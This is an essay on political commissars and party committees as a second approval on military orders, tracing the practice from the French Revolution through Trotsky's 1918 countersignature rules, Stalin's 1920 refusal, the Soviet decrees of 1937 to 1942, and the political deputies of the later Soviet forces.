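# Political commissars and party committees as a second approval on military orders

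## Political officers and what a second signature can do

A political officer is an officer whom a ruling party places in a military unit to represent it. Communist parties have made the most use of the post. The Soviet armed forces had political officers in one form or another from 1918 to 1991, and the armies of China and Vietnam have them today. Much of their work is routine, such as teaching party doctrine, maintaining morale and discipline, and dealing with the troops' personal problems. But in some armies and periods, political officers have also had a say over the commander's orders. Where this power was strongest, an order was not valid until the political officer had added a second signature, called a countersignature.

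On paper, a countersignature resembles the rule that two people must agree before anyone uses a dangerous weapon. The same idea comes up for automated weapons, where the holder of an "approver seat" would have to consent before a weapon or an automated force could act. Armies with political officers worked under such arrangements for decades. It is an open question whether the second approval restrained the use of force or kept force in the ruling party's hands, and the answer may differ between armies.

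A party that has just seized power needs officers who can move and supply a division. Training them takes years, so at first the party has to use officers from the old regime. The Bolsheviks, the communist party that took power in Russia in late 1917, relied on former tsarist officers whose loyalty they doubted. They had reason to worry, because the army had helped to decide the fate of the last tsar. The chapter *Army and the revolution 1917* describes the generals in February 1917 as arbiters between the tsar, the revolutionaries and the opposition in parliament. Fearing that disorder would spread to the front, the generals declined to support Nicholas II, and he abdicated. Training a new officer corps reduces this problem but does not end it, because a general who is a lifelong party member may still have his own ambitions or doubts about an order.

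Political officers differ a good deal in what they can do about such a general. A political commissar is equal in standing to the commander and usually has the power to countersign orders or share in decisions. When the two jointly head a unit, the arrangement is called dual command. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Political commissar* entry, Soviet commissars until 1924 equalled their commanders in rank and could veto their orders, but usually lacked military competence, which caused much tension with the professionals. A political deputy (in Russian, *zampolit*) is a Soviet political officer who is subordinate to the commander and cannot block orders. Under this system, called one-man command (*edinonachalie*), the commander alone decides and answers for the unit.

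The Chinese army adds a party committee to the pair of commander and commissar. The committee decides a unit's major matters collectively, while a smaller standing committee handles daily business. The commissar usually serves as the committee's secretary and the commander as deputy secretary (Allen, Chao and Kinsella 2013, *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*). Above all these committees sits the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Chinese Communist Party's top military body, which the party leader chairs. In Taiwan, by contrast, Allen and colleagues found political officers who had no right to interfere in operational matters. So the presence of a political officer does not necessarily mean that anyone besides the commander has to approve an order.

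### From Paris to Petrograd

The post of political officer goes back to the French Revolution. The National Convention, the revolutionary parliament, sent some of its members to the armies as "representatives on mission" to oversee conscription and watch the generals. In the spring of 1793 one of the most prominent generals, Charles-François Dumouriez, turned against the Convention, but his troops stayed loyal to the republic and he fled to the Austrians. The Catholic Textbook Project, a publisher of school histories, links the news of his treason directly to the creation that April of the Committee of Public Safety. This small executive body gradually made the representatives its own agents.

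The committee then tightened its hold on the army by decree. The October 1793 decree, reproduced by Alpha History, put the generals under the committee's surveillance and had the Convention appoint commanders-in-chief on the committee's recommendation. On 25 December, the Convention was still ordering trials of generals and officers accused of complicity with Dumouriez, more than eight months after he had gone. Robespierre presented that decree, which was printed in 1913 as *Décret, présenté par Robespierre au nom du comité de salut public*.

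These representatives had powers far beyond a veto. Earlier that December, Bourdon had obtained a decree, *Décret, sur proposition de Bourdon (de l'Oise), autorisant les représentants*, that allowed the representatives in one department to suspend or abolish all or part of the army staff there. Representatives who could abolish the staff had little need to countersign its orders. An order of February 1794, which Le Souvenir Français (2020) prints in full, gave a deputy named Dumaz the same "unlimited powers" as his colleagues and sent him to the Army of the Alps to carry out military measures that the committee had already agreed with him. The Convention sent such men mainly to see that commanders did their utmost to win, so the commissar's earliest forerunners were there at least as much to ensure that force was used as to prevent it.

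The countersignature appeared in Russia in 1917, before the Bolsheviks took power. After the tsar fell, a Provisional Government uneasily shared authority with the Petrograd Soviet, a council that spoke for workers and soldiers. Alexander Kerensky, who became minister of war that spring, attached commissars to every field army and every front, the Russian term for a group of armies. Each headquarters had one from the government, one from the Soviet and one from the soldiers' committee. They could watch the commander and his staff, countersign orders and recommend an officer's removal, but they could not remove him themselves. The Soviet took little interest in its commissars, and the war ministry ran the system. Much of the commissars' effort went into raising morale and mediating between generals and soldiers' committees, who had little patience with each other.

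Kerensky had set up the commissars, but they did not reassure him for long. In late August, by then head of the government, he accused his commander-in-chief, Lavr Kornilov, of planning a coup. *Army and the revolution 1917* disputes the charge, but whether or not there was a plot, Kerensky plainly did not think the commissars had made the high command safe.

### One order, two kinds of check

An invented order helps show what a second signature can and cannot do. A crowd has occupied the main square of a capital for a week. A general writes an order for his regiment to clear the square by dawn, with permission to fire on anyone who refuses to leave. The order has a blank line below his name for the political officer's signature.

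A loyalty check is a second approval that depends on whether an order serves those in power. Suppose a general orders troops to clear a square, and a political officer must also sign the order. The officer telephones party headquarters to ask whether the leadership wants the square cleared and whether the general is acting on its behalf. When headquarters confirms both, he signs without considering how many people may die.

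Suppose instead that he asks whether the crowd is armed, whether the law lets soldiers fire on it, and whether the police could do the job in daylight without rifles. He dislikes the answers and refuses to sign. His approval is now a check on force, because he considers whether the force ordered is lawful, necessary or wise, and can stop it if not. The form and his rank are the same in both versions, which differ only in what he asks and in his readiness to refuse when the answer is bad.

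A loyalty check can sometimes save lives. If a general orders his troops to seize the square as the first step in a coup, a political officer who cares only about the party will refuse to sign, and if his refusal holds, the people in the square will survive the night. He blocks the order only because it threatens the party. If the leadership wants the square cleared and the general, who opposes this, drafts an order keeping his regiment in barracks, the same officer will refuse to sign that order, report the general and ask for a replacement. An officer who was checking the use of force would have signed it. A count of refusals is therefore poor evidence of restraint unless one also knows which orders the officers refused and why.

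A political officer's reasons for refusing to approve an order are often hard to establish, partly because some regulations accept only one kind of reason. Trotsky (1918), in *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars*, let a Red Army commissar countermand an operational order only if he had grounds to suspect counter-revolutionary motives behind it. Under a rule like that, an officer whose conscience forbids shooting civilians has a strong reason to cite loyalty to the party instead, for instance by saying that a massacre would damage its good name. An officer who is protecting his faction can likewise cite the law.

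### What happens when one of them refuses

The effect of a second signature depends on what the rules say should happen when the two officers disagree. If both must agree, either can stop the order by not signing, so adding the second officer can make the order less likely to go out but never more likely. If either can carry out the order alone, adding the second officer can only make it more likely to be carried out. The political officer can send the regiment even if the general refuses, and it stays in barracks only if both refuse. Under either rule, the size of the effect depends on how independent the two officers' doubts are. Two officers with the same training, the same superior and the same fear of him will usually both say yes.

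A rule that both must agree also can't force a general to act. If he doesn't want to clear the square, he can decline to draft the order without anyone's signature. A party that worries about reluctant generals as well as rebellious ones therefore needs another means of control, such as an officer who reports on the general, the power to dismiss him, or a way to issue the order without him.

Such levers work on political officers as well. Substitution means replacing or bypassing an officer who refuses, so that the order still goes out. Suppose the political officer refuses to sign at midnight, the leadership relieves him, and his successor signs at one o'clock. The order then bears the two signatures the regulation requires, but the leadership needed only to find two willing men. The refusal delayed the order by an hour without blocking it. That delay can still matter if the crowd is thinning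 or the leaders are divided.

For any army, one needs to know who appoints the second approver, who can remove him, and how quickly. It also matters on what grounds he may refuse, whether he is punished for refusing on other grounds, and what happens to the order if either he or the commander refuses. Approval is hardly shared if the political officer can block the general but not the reverse, though people tend to forget the commander's side. The French representatives of 1793 and 1794 come close to that case. The central authorities chose them, their powers had no stated limit, and a general who resisted them risked his post. Kerensky's commissars were much weaker. They could withhold a signature, but if a commander ignored them, they could only recommend his dismissal and wait for the ministry to act.

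### Two readings of the record

One view is that shared approval slows and moderates the use of force. A commander who has to explain himself to a colleague will drop some orders he would have given in anger or on bad information, and will draft others with more care. The political officer is well placed to object, because he is outside the professional chain of command and part of his job is to know the mood of the troops. He also has to sign any order that goes out, which ought to make him cautious.

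But requiring two signatures can weaken each man's sense of responsibility as easily as strengthen it, if each assumes that the other has checked the order. Delay also does not guarantee restraint, since a regiment that reaches the square a day late may fire just as freely.

The rival view is that a second approval makes force more dependable for the party. A leadership that mistrusts its generals may not dare to bring troops into the capital. With a trusted man beside each general, it can give orders it would not otherwise have risked. A commander inclined to delay knows that he has a witness, and the soldiers can take the second signature as proof that the order comes from the leadership. On this view, the political officer's veto exists for the rare general who wants to use the army for his own ends.

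One weakness of this argument is that the second officer may waver too. If he lives with the regiment for years, he may come to share its outlook, and then the party has two doubtful men at headquarters instead of one. Shared command also breeds quarrels, and an army whose leaders are quarrelling is not very dependable for anyone.

Many cases fit both views. If a second approver stops a general who has gone rogue, or stops a false alarm from starting a battle, the party did not want that force used either. The views make different predictions when the leadership wants force and the officers on the spot do not. The best evidence for moderation would be a political officer who refused an order the party's leaders wanted, because he judged it unlawful or likely to kill people needlessly, and who was not overruled. The evidence would be stronger still if he kept his post afterwards. Even a few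 such cases would count for a great deal. Orders that became milder after the commander and the political officer argued would be weaker evidence.

Evidence for dependability would instead include political officers who signed promptly and pressed hesitant commanders to act, quick replacement of anyone who refused, and punishment afterwards. Timing would also help, because a party that introduces the second signature when it fears disloyalty and drops it when it badly needs to win battles probably sees the signature as a way to control its officers.

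Surviving documents will understate both effects. A commander who expects a refusal may never write the order, and a commander who would have refused an order may go along because the commissar is in the room. Neither case leaves a written record, so an absence of recorded refusals is compatible with either view. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from the few occasions when an officer refused and somebody recorded what happened to the order.

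## The Red Army's countersignature, 1918 to 1942

One of the best-known refusals to countersign an order came in August 1920, during the Red Army's war with Poland, when Joseph Stalin would not sign an order moving a cavalry army from one front to another. He was then a political member of the council that ran the cavalry's front, and the council's orders needed a political member's signature. Leon Trotsky, the head of the Bolsheviks' military commissariat, had set the rules for that signature two years earlier.

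### Trotsky's order of 6 April 1918

In early 1918 the Bolsheviks had very few troops. Tony Cliff, a British Trotskyist writer, cites an official Soviet history's estimate that only 30,000 to 50,000 soldiers stayed on from the old army. The party also had the Red Guard, a workers' militia with about 20,000 members in Petrograd, many of them unarmed. Trained officers were even scarcer. According to Pygmy Wars' *Commanders in the Red Army*, the army needed at least 55,000 commanders at the start of 1919, but its own courses had produced fewer than 2,000 by then.

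Trotsky filled the gap with former officers of the tsar's army, whom the Bolsheviks called "military specialists". About 75,000 of them served in the Red Army, some voluntarily and others under compulsion. Pygmy Wars cites the historian Kavtaradze's estimate that they made up 85 percent of front commanders, 82 percent of army commanders and 70 percent of division commanders over the civil war as a whole. Most of the senior commanders whose orders needed a countersignature were therefore former tsarist officers.

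During the revolution many units had elected their officers. *Red Army Mass Mobilization* (2013) describes how authority passed from these elected officers to specialists whom a central military council appointed. Trotsky compared the change to replacing workers' control of factories with a single manager. Soldiers could no longer vote out a commander they suspected, which gave the party more reason to put its own representative beside him.

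Trotsky's (1918) order *On Military Commissars and Members of Military Councils* called the commissar "the direct political agent of Soviet power within the army". The commissar was to take part in all the commander's work, receive reports and dispatches along with him, and countersign his orders. An order from a Military Council, the body at the head of a larger command, was valid only if the military members and at least one commissar had signed it. The phrase "at least one" mattered later, because a council with two commissars could issue a valid order without the signature of one of them.

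By signing an operational order, the commissar vouched that the commander had issued it for operational reasons and not counter-revolutionary ones. He did not vouch that the order was a good one, and Trotsky held the commander alone responsible for its success. A commissar who was unhappy with a purely military order could report this to the Military Council above him, but he could not countermand the order without grounds to suspect counter-revolution.

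A commissar checked the general's motives before signing an order. Once he had signed, the order had the force of law and "must be obeyed at any cost". He then had to make sure that the troops carried it out to the letter, and Trotsky gave him all the authority and resources of the state to do so. A commissar who knowingly allowed disobedience faced immediate dismissal and prosecution.

Under these rules, a humane commissar could do little about the invented order to clear a square. If he thought the general was loyal but the order would kill people needlessly, he could complain to the council above, but the regiment would still march at dawn. His one possible argument would rest on another duty Trotsky gave commissars, which was to ensure that military institutions did not become weapons "turned against the workers and peasants". He could claim that shooting a crowd of workers was such a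 use of the army, and so counter-revolutionary by definition. But he would have to persuade superiors who could call the same crowd counter-revolutionary, and he would risk prosecution if they disagreed.

Under Trotsky's rules, the commissar's countersignature was a loyalty check with a procedure for complaints. The appointment rules made him independent of the general but not of the party's leaders. The Council of People's Commissars, the Bolshevik government, chose the commissars on the Supreme Military Council. The military authorities had to agree on district commissars with the leaders of the local soviet. A central bureau sent instructions to all the commissars.

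### Stalin's refusal in August 1920

By the summer of 1920 the Red Army was fighting both Poland and Pyotr Wrangel's White army, which held the Crimea. Mikhail Tukhachevsky's Western Front was advancing through Belorussia towards Warsaw. Alexander Egorov's South-Western Front was facing Wrangel as well as fighting the Poles in Ukraine. Its strongest force against the Poles, Semyon Budyonny's First Cavalry Army, was heading for the city of Lwów.

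The commander-in-chief, Sergei Kamenev, planned for the two fronts to operate separately until Brest-Litovsk fell, when Tukhachevsky would take command of all the forces facing Poland (Croll, 2002, *Mikhail Tukhachevsky in the Russian Civil War*). Brest-Litovsk fell on 1 August. The next day the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, decided to transfer the cavalry and two other armies to the Western Front. Lenin told Stalin in a telegram (*To Stalin*, published in 1945) that the fronts would separate so that Stalin could "deal exclusively with Wrangel".

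Stalin took this badly. According to Ratkovsky (2023), in *Сталин*, a Russian study of Stalin's civil war years, he replied that the Politburo should not busy itself with trifles. He added that he could work at the front for two more weeks at most and that Moscow should look for a replacement. Lenin was puzzled and asked for his reasons on 3 August, in *Telegram to J. V. Stalin* (published in 1959). Days passed without a transfer. *Telegram to Joseph Stalin, August 11, 1920* (1920) shows Lenin still urging Stalin to take the whole of the Crimea and describing Britain's pressure on Poland to accept Soviet terms as a great victory. Neither telegram suggests that Lenin thought the cavalry's move was a matter of hours.

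Kamenev had sent a directive for the transfer, and Egorov's headquarters had to issue its own order to put it into effect. On 13 August Stalin refused to sign that order. In a telegram to Kamenev, which Ratkovsky prints, he argued that the directive needlessly upset the grouping of armies that had already gone over to the attack. He wrote that Kamenev should have sent it three days earlier, when the cavalry stood in reserve, or later, after the cavalry had taken Lwów, and that sending it now would only cause confusion and a harmful delay.

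These are military objections about timing, and Stalin does not accuse Kamenev, a former tsarist colonel, of treason. Under the 1918 wording, a commissar with such objections should have let the order go and complained to the council above. But Stalin also sat in the Politburo, and a rule written to keep commissars out of operations was unlikely to deter him. The Politburo had approved the move eleven days before he obstructed it. He was therefore using the signature, which was meant to stop generals from defying the party, to defy the commander-in-chief and his own colleagues.

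Ratkovsky's account of these days does not identify who signed in Stalin's place. Berzin, the other political member of the front's council, is the most likely candidate. He had signed a document with Egorov in July and was still at his post after Stalin left for Moscow. Under Trotsky's rule, one commissar's signature was enough. If Berzin did sign, this is a clear example of substitution that did not require Stalin's dismissal.

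Stalin's refusal to sign accounts for at most about three days of delay, because by 16 August Budyonny had an order from Tukhachevsky to leave the Lwów area. Other people had already caused longer delays. Wollenberg, in *The Red Army*, points out that Kamenev did not order the cavalry to regroup until 11 August, ten days after Brest-Litovsk fell. Weapons and Warfare's *Command of Polish Regiment during Polish–Soviet war* describes two weeks of hesitation by Kamenev after he first explored the idea, as well as slow transmission and repeated arguments among Kamenev, Tukhachevsky and Stalin. Even after the order reached him, Budyonny kept attacking Lwów until 20 August.

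Those last four days had nothing to do with a countersignature. Wollenberg, a German ex-communist who had served in the Red Army, blames them on Stalin and Kliment Voroshilov, the cavalry's commissar, who he says induced the troops to disobey. He wrote as an enemy of Stalin, so his claims about motives call for some caution. If he is right, Voroshilov did what Trotsky had threatened to prosecute commissars for.

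Whether the cavalry could have saved the Soviet campaign is a separate question. Józef Piłsudski, the Polish commander, attacked Tukhachevsky's open left flank on 16 August and met only a few thousand men. Tukhachevsky later argued that the cavalry, even if it had come late, would have taken the Poles in the rear and defeated them. Piłsudski partly agreed, which is strong evidence because a victorious general usually has little reason to say that he was lucky. According to Wollenberg, he thought that concentrating Budyonny's cavalry around Zamość and Hrubieszów would have ruined his plan, and he saw its absence as one of the few bright spots in a desperate situation.

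But Piłsudski also thought that Tukhachevsky had no right to complain, because if he needed the southern armies, he should have waited for them before advancing to the Vistula. Wollenberg replies that Tukhachevsky did not command those armies. On the opposite flank, the Soviet 4th Army marched north-west and lost touch with headquarters. Croll traces the defeat to several causes, above all to methods of class warfare that had worked in Russia but did not suit Poland. Weapons and Warfare likewise holds that no single person was to blame.

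The cavalry's absence probably mattered a good deal, but the unsigned order probably mattered much less. Had Stalin signed at once on 13 August, Budyonny would have had only three days to break off his advance and reach the new area before Piłsudski struck. Zamość is about 110 kilometres from Lwów in a straight line, and the cavalry had been fighting hard. An order in the first days of August would have given him a real chance, but the men in Moscow failed to send one.

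Stalin refused because he wanted the cavalry to keep attacking one city, while Kamenev wanted it to help attack another. A check on force would include asking whether an order was wise, as Stalin did, but his alternative would have led to just as much fighting in a different place.

Stalin suffered little for it. On 14 August the party secretary, Nikolai Krestinsky, asked him to come to Moscow as soon as possible to discuss his friction with Kamenev in person. Stalin had asked for a replacement twelve days before, so the summons does not look like a punishment. The Politburo was harsher that month with another pair, the commander Tukhachevsky and his political colleague Ivar Smilga. Lenin's *Decisions of the Politbureau of the C.C., R.C.P.(B.)* (1920) censured both over an order from the Western Front's council. The two men had acted together, so Smilga had not caught the mistake, if it was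 one, and he shared the blame for it.

### Commissars removed and restored, 1924 to 1941

The distrust behind the system outlived the civil war. neodemocracy's *Army subversion in the Civil War and the 1920s* (2016), which reposts a scholarly text, quotes the political police, the GPU, which warned in March 1922 that émigré monarchists and liberals meant to use the military specialists for espionage. A year later the GPU reported that Wrangel's intelligence network was trying to break down morale by planting agents in command posts. Former White officers could still serve in the Red Army, and successive amnesties were increasing their number.

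In 1924 the party ended the commissars' veto and began to put commissars under the commanders, partly because the two had quarreled. The party also hoped to produce officers who needed no supervision, since there is much less reason to have a second communist sign a commander's orders if he is a convinced communist himself. Croll traces a version of this idea to Tukhachevsky, who during the civil war worked on "unified command" and on training Red commanders to exercise it.

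The commissars came back in 1937, although by that reasoning they should have faded away as the old specialists retired. The Council of People's Commissars of the USSR published the decree on 25 May in its *Collection of laws and regulations of the Workers' and Peasants' Government* (1937). It set up Military Councils in the districts and military commissars throughout the army, and a detailed statute on commissars followed on 15 August. The decree's title gives no reason, but its date suggests a link to the military purges. In June Stalin had Tukhachevsky, by then a marshal and one of the most senior men in the army, shot as a traitor. The decree was published before the worst of the purges, so it looks more like preparation for them than a repair afterwards, though the Encyclopedia of Ukraine places the commissars' return after them.

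Fear of the officers explains the 1937 switch better than it explains any of the others, but it does not explain why the purge also fell on the political officers. Yan Gamarnik, who headed the army's political administration, killed himself in 1937. His successor was Lev Mekhlis, a former personal secretary of Stalin's who had edited the party newspaper *Pravda*. By an older estimate, Mekhlis oversaw the removal of at least 20,000 of the army's 30,000 commissars. In 1938 he telegraphed Stalin from the Far East that he had dismissed all 215 political workers there and that most were under arrest. Stalin evidently did not think he had enough trusted men to place one beside each general.

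Commissars appointed in such conditions would have found it dangerous to refuse an order from above, and perhaps almost as dangerous to sign one that failed. During the war with Finland in the winter of 1939 to 1940, Stalin sent Mekhlis to find out why the Finns were beating the Red Army. Mekhlis blamed treachery. He had one commander, Alexei Vinogradov, tried and shot in front of the troops, along with his chief of staff and the head of his political department.

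The commissars lost their equal standing again five months after that war ended. On 12 August 1940 the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet of the USSR, which issued decrees in the name of the Soviet parliament, repealed the statute of 1937 in *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940). Its reasons were that the institution had "already fulfilled its basic tasks" and that the commanders had "in recent years gained greatly in strength". The Presidium called the commander "the absolute director of troops" and made him responsible for political work too, with a deputy for political affairs under him.

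The second reason is hard to take at face value. In those "recent years", Stalin had killed or imprisoned much of the high command, and the war with Finland had embarrassed the rest. The Presidium also did not say what the commissars' basic tasks had been. The stated purpose of increasing the commander's authority makes more sense. The army had just fought badly and needed officers who would give orders without worrying about who was watching, but many had learned to be wary.

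This arrangement lasted eleven months. Germany invaded on 22 June 1941 and destroyed whole Soviet armies within weeks. On 16 July the Presidium, in *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), restored the commissars in regiments, divisions, staffs and military schools, and put political instructors in companies. It explained that the war had "fundamentally changed the conditions of work" and made the commanders' job more complicated, so political workers had to help them in military matters as well. It said the same thing had happened in the civil war, and did not mention disloyalty.

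Trotsky had excused the commissars of 1918 from responsibility for military success, whereas the order of 1941 gave the commissar full responsibility "equally with the commander". He was to support the commander's authority and exercise "rigid control over the fulfillment of all orders issued by the high command". The English text published that autumn has no clause requiring a second signature on the commander's orders. The commissar was also answerable for his unit's readiness "to fight to the last drop of blood", which gave him a strong incentive to keep troops in place when a retreat might save them.

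### Mekhlis at Kerch, May 1942

The Kerch peninsula is the eastern end of the Crimea, joined to the rest by an isthmus about ten miles wide. In the spring of 1942 the Crimean Front, under General Dmitri Kozlov, held it with three armies and was trying to break out to the west. The fullest account in English is *Active Defense, South*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the war in Russia. According to it, Mekhlis joined the front in March as the representative of the Stavka, the Soviet high command. He was also the Red Army's chief political officer and a deputy people's commissar for defence.

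Mekhlis came from Moscow with the right to report to Stalin. He had far more personal influence than Kozlov and a record of getting officers shot. He was not Kozlov's commissar in the usual sense, because the front had its own chief political officer. His conduct at Kerch therefore shows what a political overseer could do to a commander, but it is only indirect evidence of what a countersignature did.

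Kozlov's advantage in numbers should have kept him safe. Aleksandr Vasilevskiy, then deputy chief of the General Staff, put the front's strength at 21 rifle divisions, 347 tanks against 180 German ones, and 3,577 guns and mortars against 2,472. Erich von Manstein, who commanded the German 11th Army, could spare six German and three Romanian divisions for the attack, and told his superiors in April that the difference in strength was too great. He went ahead only after Hitler promised him an air corps.

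The Soviet troops were badly placed, with many of them forward on the northern half of the line, ready to attack. Manstein struck in the south on 8 May. His infantry crossed the main anti-tank ditch that morning, and German aircraft flew more than 2,000 sorties on the first day. His tanks turned north and closed a pocket on 11 May, and the city of Kerch fell four days later. The Germans counted 170,000 prisoners. *Active Defense, South* cites one Soviet account of 176,000 men lost and 120,000 evacuated across the strait.

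Konstantin Simonov, a war correspondent who saw the disaster, held Mekhlis responsible. He wrote that Mekhlis forbade the men to dig trenches, in case digging weakened their offensive spirit, and moved heavy artillery and army staffs up to the front. By his account, Kozlov was too frightened of Mekhlis to argue. Simonov also thought Mekhlis was brave and sincerely convinced that he was right. If this is accurate, Mekhlis overrode basic defensive precautions by intimidation, without needing to withhold his signature.

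Soviet military writers spread the blame more widely, and they disagree about what Moscow wanted. Vasilevskiy maintained that in late April the Stavka had told Kozlov and Mekhlis to stop preparing an offensive, build a defence in depth and expect the main German attack on their left. He thought the two men had ignored good advice, and he called them and Kozlov's chief of staff and chief political officer "manifest incompetents". According to a later official Soviet history, the front was ready to launch its own attack on the day the Germans moved. That version makes it harder to blame the forward deployment on Mekhlis alone, because Moscow had wanted the Crimea liberated that spring.

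Vasilevskiy also accused the front of waiting 48 hours to carry out a 10 May order to withdraw to a rear line. *Active Defense, South* is a little less critical, noting that Soviet troops had already manned one of the lines behind the front on 9 May. It also counts Manstein's plan and the German air force among the causes of the defeat. Mekhlis probably did great harm at Kerch, but the claim that he lost the battle by himself depends heavily on Simonov.

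As the front was collapsing, Mekhlis tried to blame Kozlov, complaining to Stalin that he had failed to prepare and asking for a new commander. Stalin answered that Mekhlis was behaving like a "detached observer" when he was the Stavka's responsible representative, and that if he had seen the attack coming, he should have corrected the defences on the spot. Under Trotsky's rules, a commissar could have answered that operations were the general's business, but Mekhlis no longer had that defence. He lost both his high posts and dropped two ranks. Kozlov also lost his post and rank, as did his chief of staff, his chief political officer and two of the three army commanders.

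There is little sign of restraint in this episode. None of these accounts describes Mekhlis stopping an attack or letting troops give up a position to save lives. According to Simonov, he pressed so hard for attack that he weakened the defence, and Stalin then punished him for losing. Kozlov's silence also did damage. One argument for having two people lead a unit is that each may see what the other has missed. But if one can have the other shot, the weaker man will probably keep his doubts to himself, and the unit may end up worse informed than it would be under either of them alone.

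### The decree of 9 October 1942

The commissars lost their equal standing for the last time five months after Kerch, while the Germans were fighting inside Stalingrad. The Presidium explained its decision at unusual length in *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942). It wrote that the commissar system had grown up "on the soil of a certain distrust for the commanding cadres", when the army relied on old specialists who were alien to Soviet power. It added that the state had since trained its own commanders, who had proved their devotion in hard battles, so the soil for the system had "completely fallen away".

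The Presidium then made a practical case for one-man command. It warned that keeping the commissars could become "a drag on the improvement of the administration of troops". The arrangement also put the commissars themselves in "a false position", presumably because they answered for battles that someone else was supposed to direct. The army also needed officers, and many commissars now had experience of modern war, so the decree provided for moving more of the best prepared into command posts. TIME that month expected the change to supply thousands of replacements for officers killed during the summer, and read the decision as proof that Stalin trusted his officers.

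The Presidium also wanted people to read it that way, but its history went from the old specialists of the civil war to the steady improvement of Soviet commanders, leaving out the return of the commissars in 1937 and 1941. By 1937 the presence of former tsarist officers could no longer explain a nationwide system of supervision. The Presidium had also claimed in 1940 that the commissars' work was done, but it restored them the following summer, citing the strain of war. In 1942 it cited experience of the same war as a reason to abolish them.

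The leadership's distrust of its officers fits the start of the second signature well, as the Presidium itself eventually admitted, and it also fits the timing of the signature's return in 1937. The case is weaker for 1941. The official reasons that year were workload and morale, though a leadership that was shooting generals for defeat is unlikely to have trusted them. It is also not certain that the signature returned in 1941, because the published order restores the commissar's equal standing without mentioning his signature.

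Distrust of the officers explains the removals less well. In 1924 the police were still warning about enemy agents among the commanders, and in 1940 the purge was a recent memory, yet the party subordinated the commissars both times. Distrust may have been necessary for restoring them, but it clearly was not enough to keep them. The other pressure was most likely the trouble caused by divided command, which the Red Army felt in the quarrels of the early 1920s and again after Finland and Kerch. Military need cannot explain everything either, because the commissars returned in July 1941, when the army's need for efficient command was as great as it had ever been. The leadership seems to have weighed its fear that the officers would betray it against its fear that they would lose. It is hard to be more exact with only a handful of changes to go on.

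The decrees of 1940, 1941 and 1942 justify keeping or removing the second officer on grounds of loyalty, morale, authority and the efficient direction of troops. None of them cites restraining the use of force as a reason to keep him, or treats the loss of that restraint as a drawback of removing him. A commissar may still have occasionally talked a commander out of a pointless attack, but the drafters did not claim that this was his purpose.

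The decree of October 1942 turned the commissars into political deputies with the same ranks and insignia as other officers. Mekhlis did well under the new system and was a lieutenant general by December. In 1944, as the political member of a front's military council, he denounced General Ivan Petrov to Stalin, who removed Petrov from command.

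## Soviet political deputies without a veto, 1942 to 1991

After October 1942 a Soviet commander could issue an order on his own signature, but he still had a political deputy. The party kept these officers in the forces until 1991. By early that year they made up 12 percent of all serving officers, according to *Emerging Civil-Military Relations* (Reppert 1991), a study for the US Army War College.

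A political deputy spent most of his day counselling and teaching soldiers, which had little to do with controlling his commander. Connolly (1981), in *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command*, compared him to an American army chaplain because he advised soldiers on family problems and personal affairs. In many units, he spent much of his time counselling young men about hygiene and drink. He also taught political classes and ran "socialist competition", contests for the best training results. The commander was responsible for the results of all this work, including the political training.

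### How the party could still reach a commander

The political deputies belonged to the Main Political Administration, which ran party work throughout the army and navy. Reppert called it "an institution with two masters". On the state side it came under the Ministry of Defence, and on the party side under the Central Committee, which formally ran the party between congresses. According to the CIA's *Political Control of the Soviet Armed Forces* (1980), a political deputy had to inform his commander of his activities but also answered to the political officer at the next level up. General Aleksei Yepishev, who had headed the administration since 1962, answered to the Politburo for the forces' political reliability. Political officers could therefore pass their opinion of a colonel up to Moscow through a channel that his military superiors did not control.

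The party also had power over officers' careers. The political deputy assessed his commander's political record for the fitness reports, and the party treated promotions, postings and transfers as political matters. Until very late in the Soviet period, an officer had to belong to the party to rise above captain. A separate department of the Central Committee supervised the list of senior posts that nobody could fill without party approval. CIA analysts took this division of labour as a sign that the leadership wanted several controls over the military rather than just one.

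Officers who belonged to the party were also subject to its discipline. A commander outranked his political deputy, but his subordinates could criticise him at party meetings. RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army; professional autonomy versus political integration* (1966), by the political scientist Roman Kolkowicz, lists "denunciation sessions" among the party's means of control. Officers were never sure of their standing, because it depended on a political assessment. Expulsion from the party would have been ruinous for an officer whose promotion required membership.

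The party also received reports from the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB's "special departments" in the forces worked mainly on counter-intelligence, but they also used informers to monitor the political reliability of military personnel, including the political deputies. The party could compare these reports with the deputies' own.

Suppose that a colonel commanding a regiment cuts political lectures to give his tank crews more gunnery practice. Connolly found disputes over training time in the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*. The deputy cannot countermand the decision, so he first argues with the colonel in private. If that fails, he reports to the political department above him, whose chief can take the matter to the division's commander. The division's commander can then order the regiment to restore the lectures. The deputy can also have the subject raised at a party meeting,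 where junior officers may criticise the colonel. Some months later, the deputy assesses the colonel's political record. A colonel who foresees all this may decide not to cut the lectures.

The colonel also has power over the deputy. He is the deputy's superior and signs the regiment's daily orders for political training, and the deputy needs his cooperation to advance. If the regiment performs badly, both men suffer. Connolly and the CIA's analysts therefore thought the two usually had good reason to settle their quarrels quietly.

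The commander of an army, fleet or military district chaired a military council, whose members included the head of the political department, the chief of staff, the first deputy commander and the civilian party secretary for the area. A member who disagreed with a decision could report this to the next level up, but the commander signed and issued the council's orders. Trotsky's commissars had much the same right to complain, but they could also block an order they found suspect, which council members could not do.

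None of this would have done much for the people in the invented square. The deputy could telephone his superiors during the night and hope that one of them would cancel the order. If nobody did, the regiment would march at dawn, and his other means of influence would take effect weeks or months later. Those means also affected a commander's standing with the party, so if the leadership wanted the square cleared, a general with scruples about shooting a crowd had more to fear from them than one without.

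### Kolkowicz, Odom and Colton

Western scholars disagreed for decades about how much the party needed these controls. In *The Soviet Military and the Communist Party* (1967), Kolkowicz argued that the party and the military were in conflict. He thought officers everywhere tend to become a closed elite with its own expertise, and that a party committed to equality and ideological obedience would see such an elite as a rival, especially since it had the weapons. The party therefore kept several sources of authority in each unit, even when this harmed efficiency. He expected it to relax its controls when an outside threat was acute or the leadership was divided, and to tighten them again afterwards.

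One of Kolkowicz's better pieces of evidence was the fall of Marshal Georgy Zhukov. As defence minister in the mid-1950s, Zhukov tried to curb the political officers, and Nikita Khrushchev dismissed him in 1957. Khrushchev then encouraged large numbers of servicemen to join the party. In 1967 the party also restored political deputies in the companies, which had gone without them for 12 years. But Kolkowicz's rule about outside threats has a serious exception in July 1941, when the party brought the commissars back during the German invasion.

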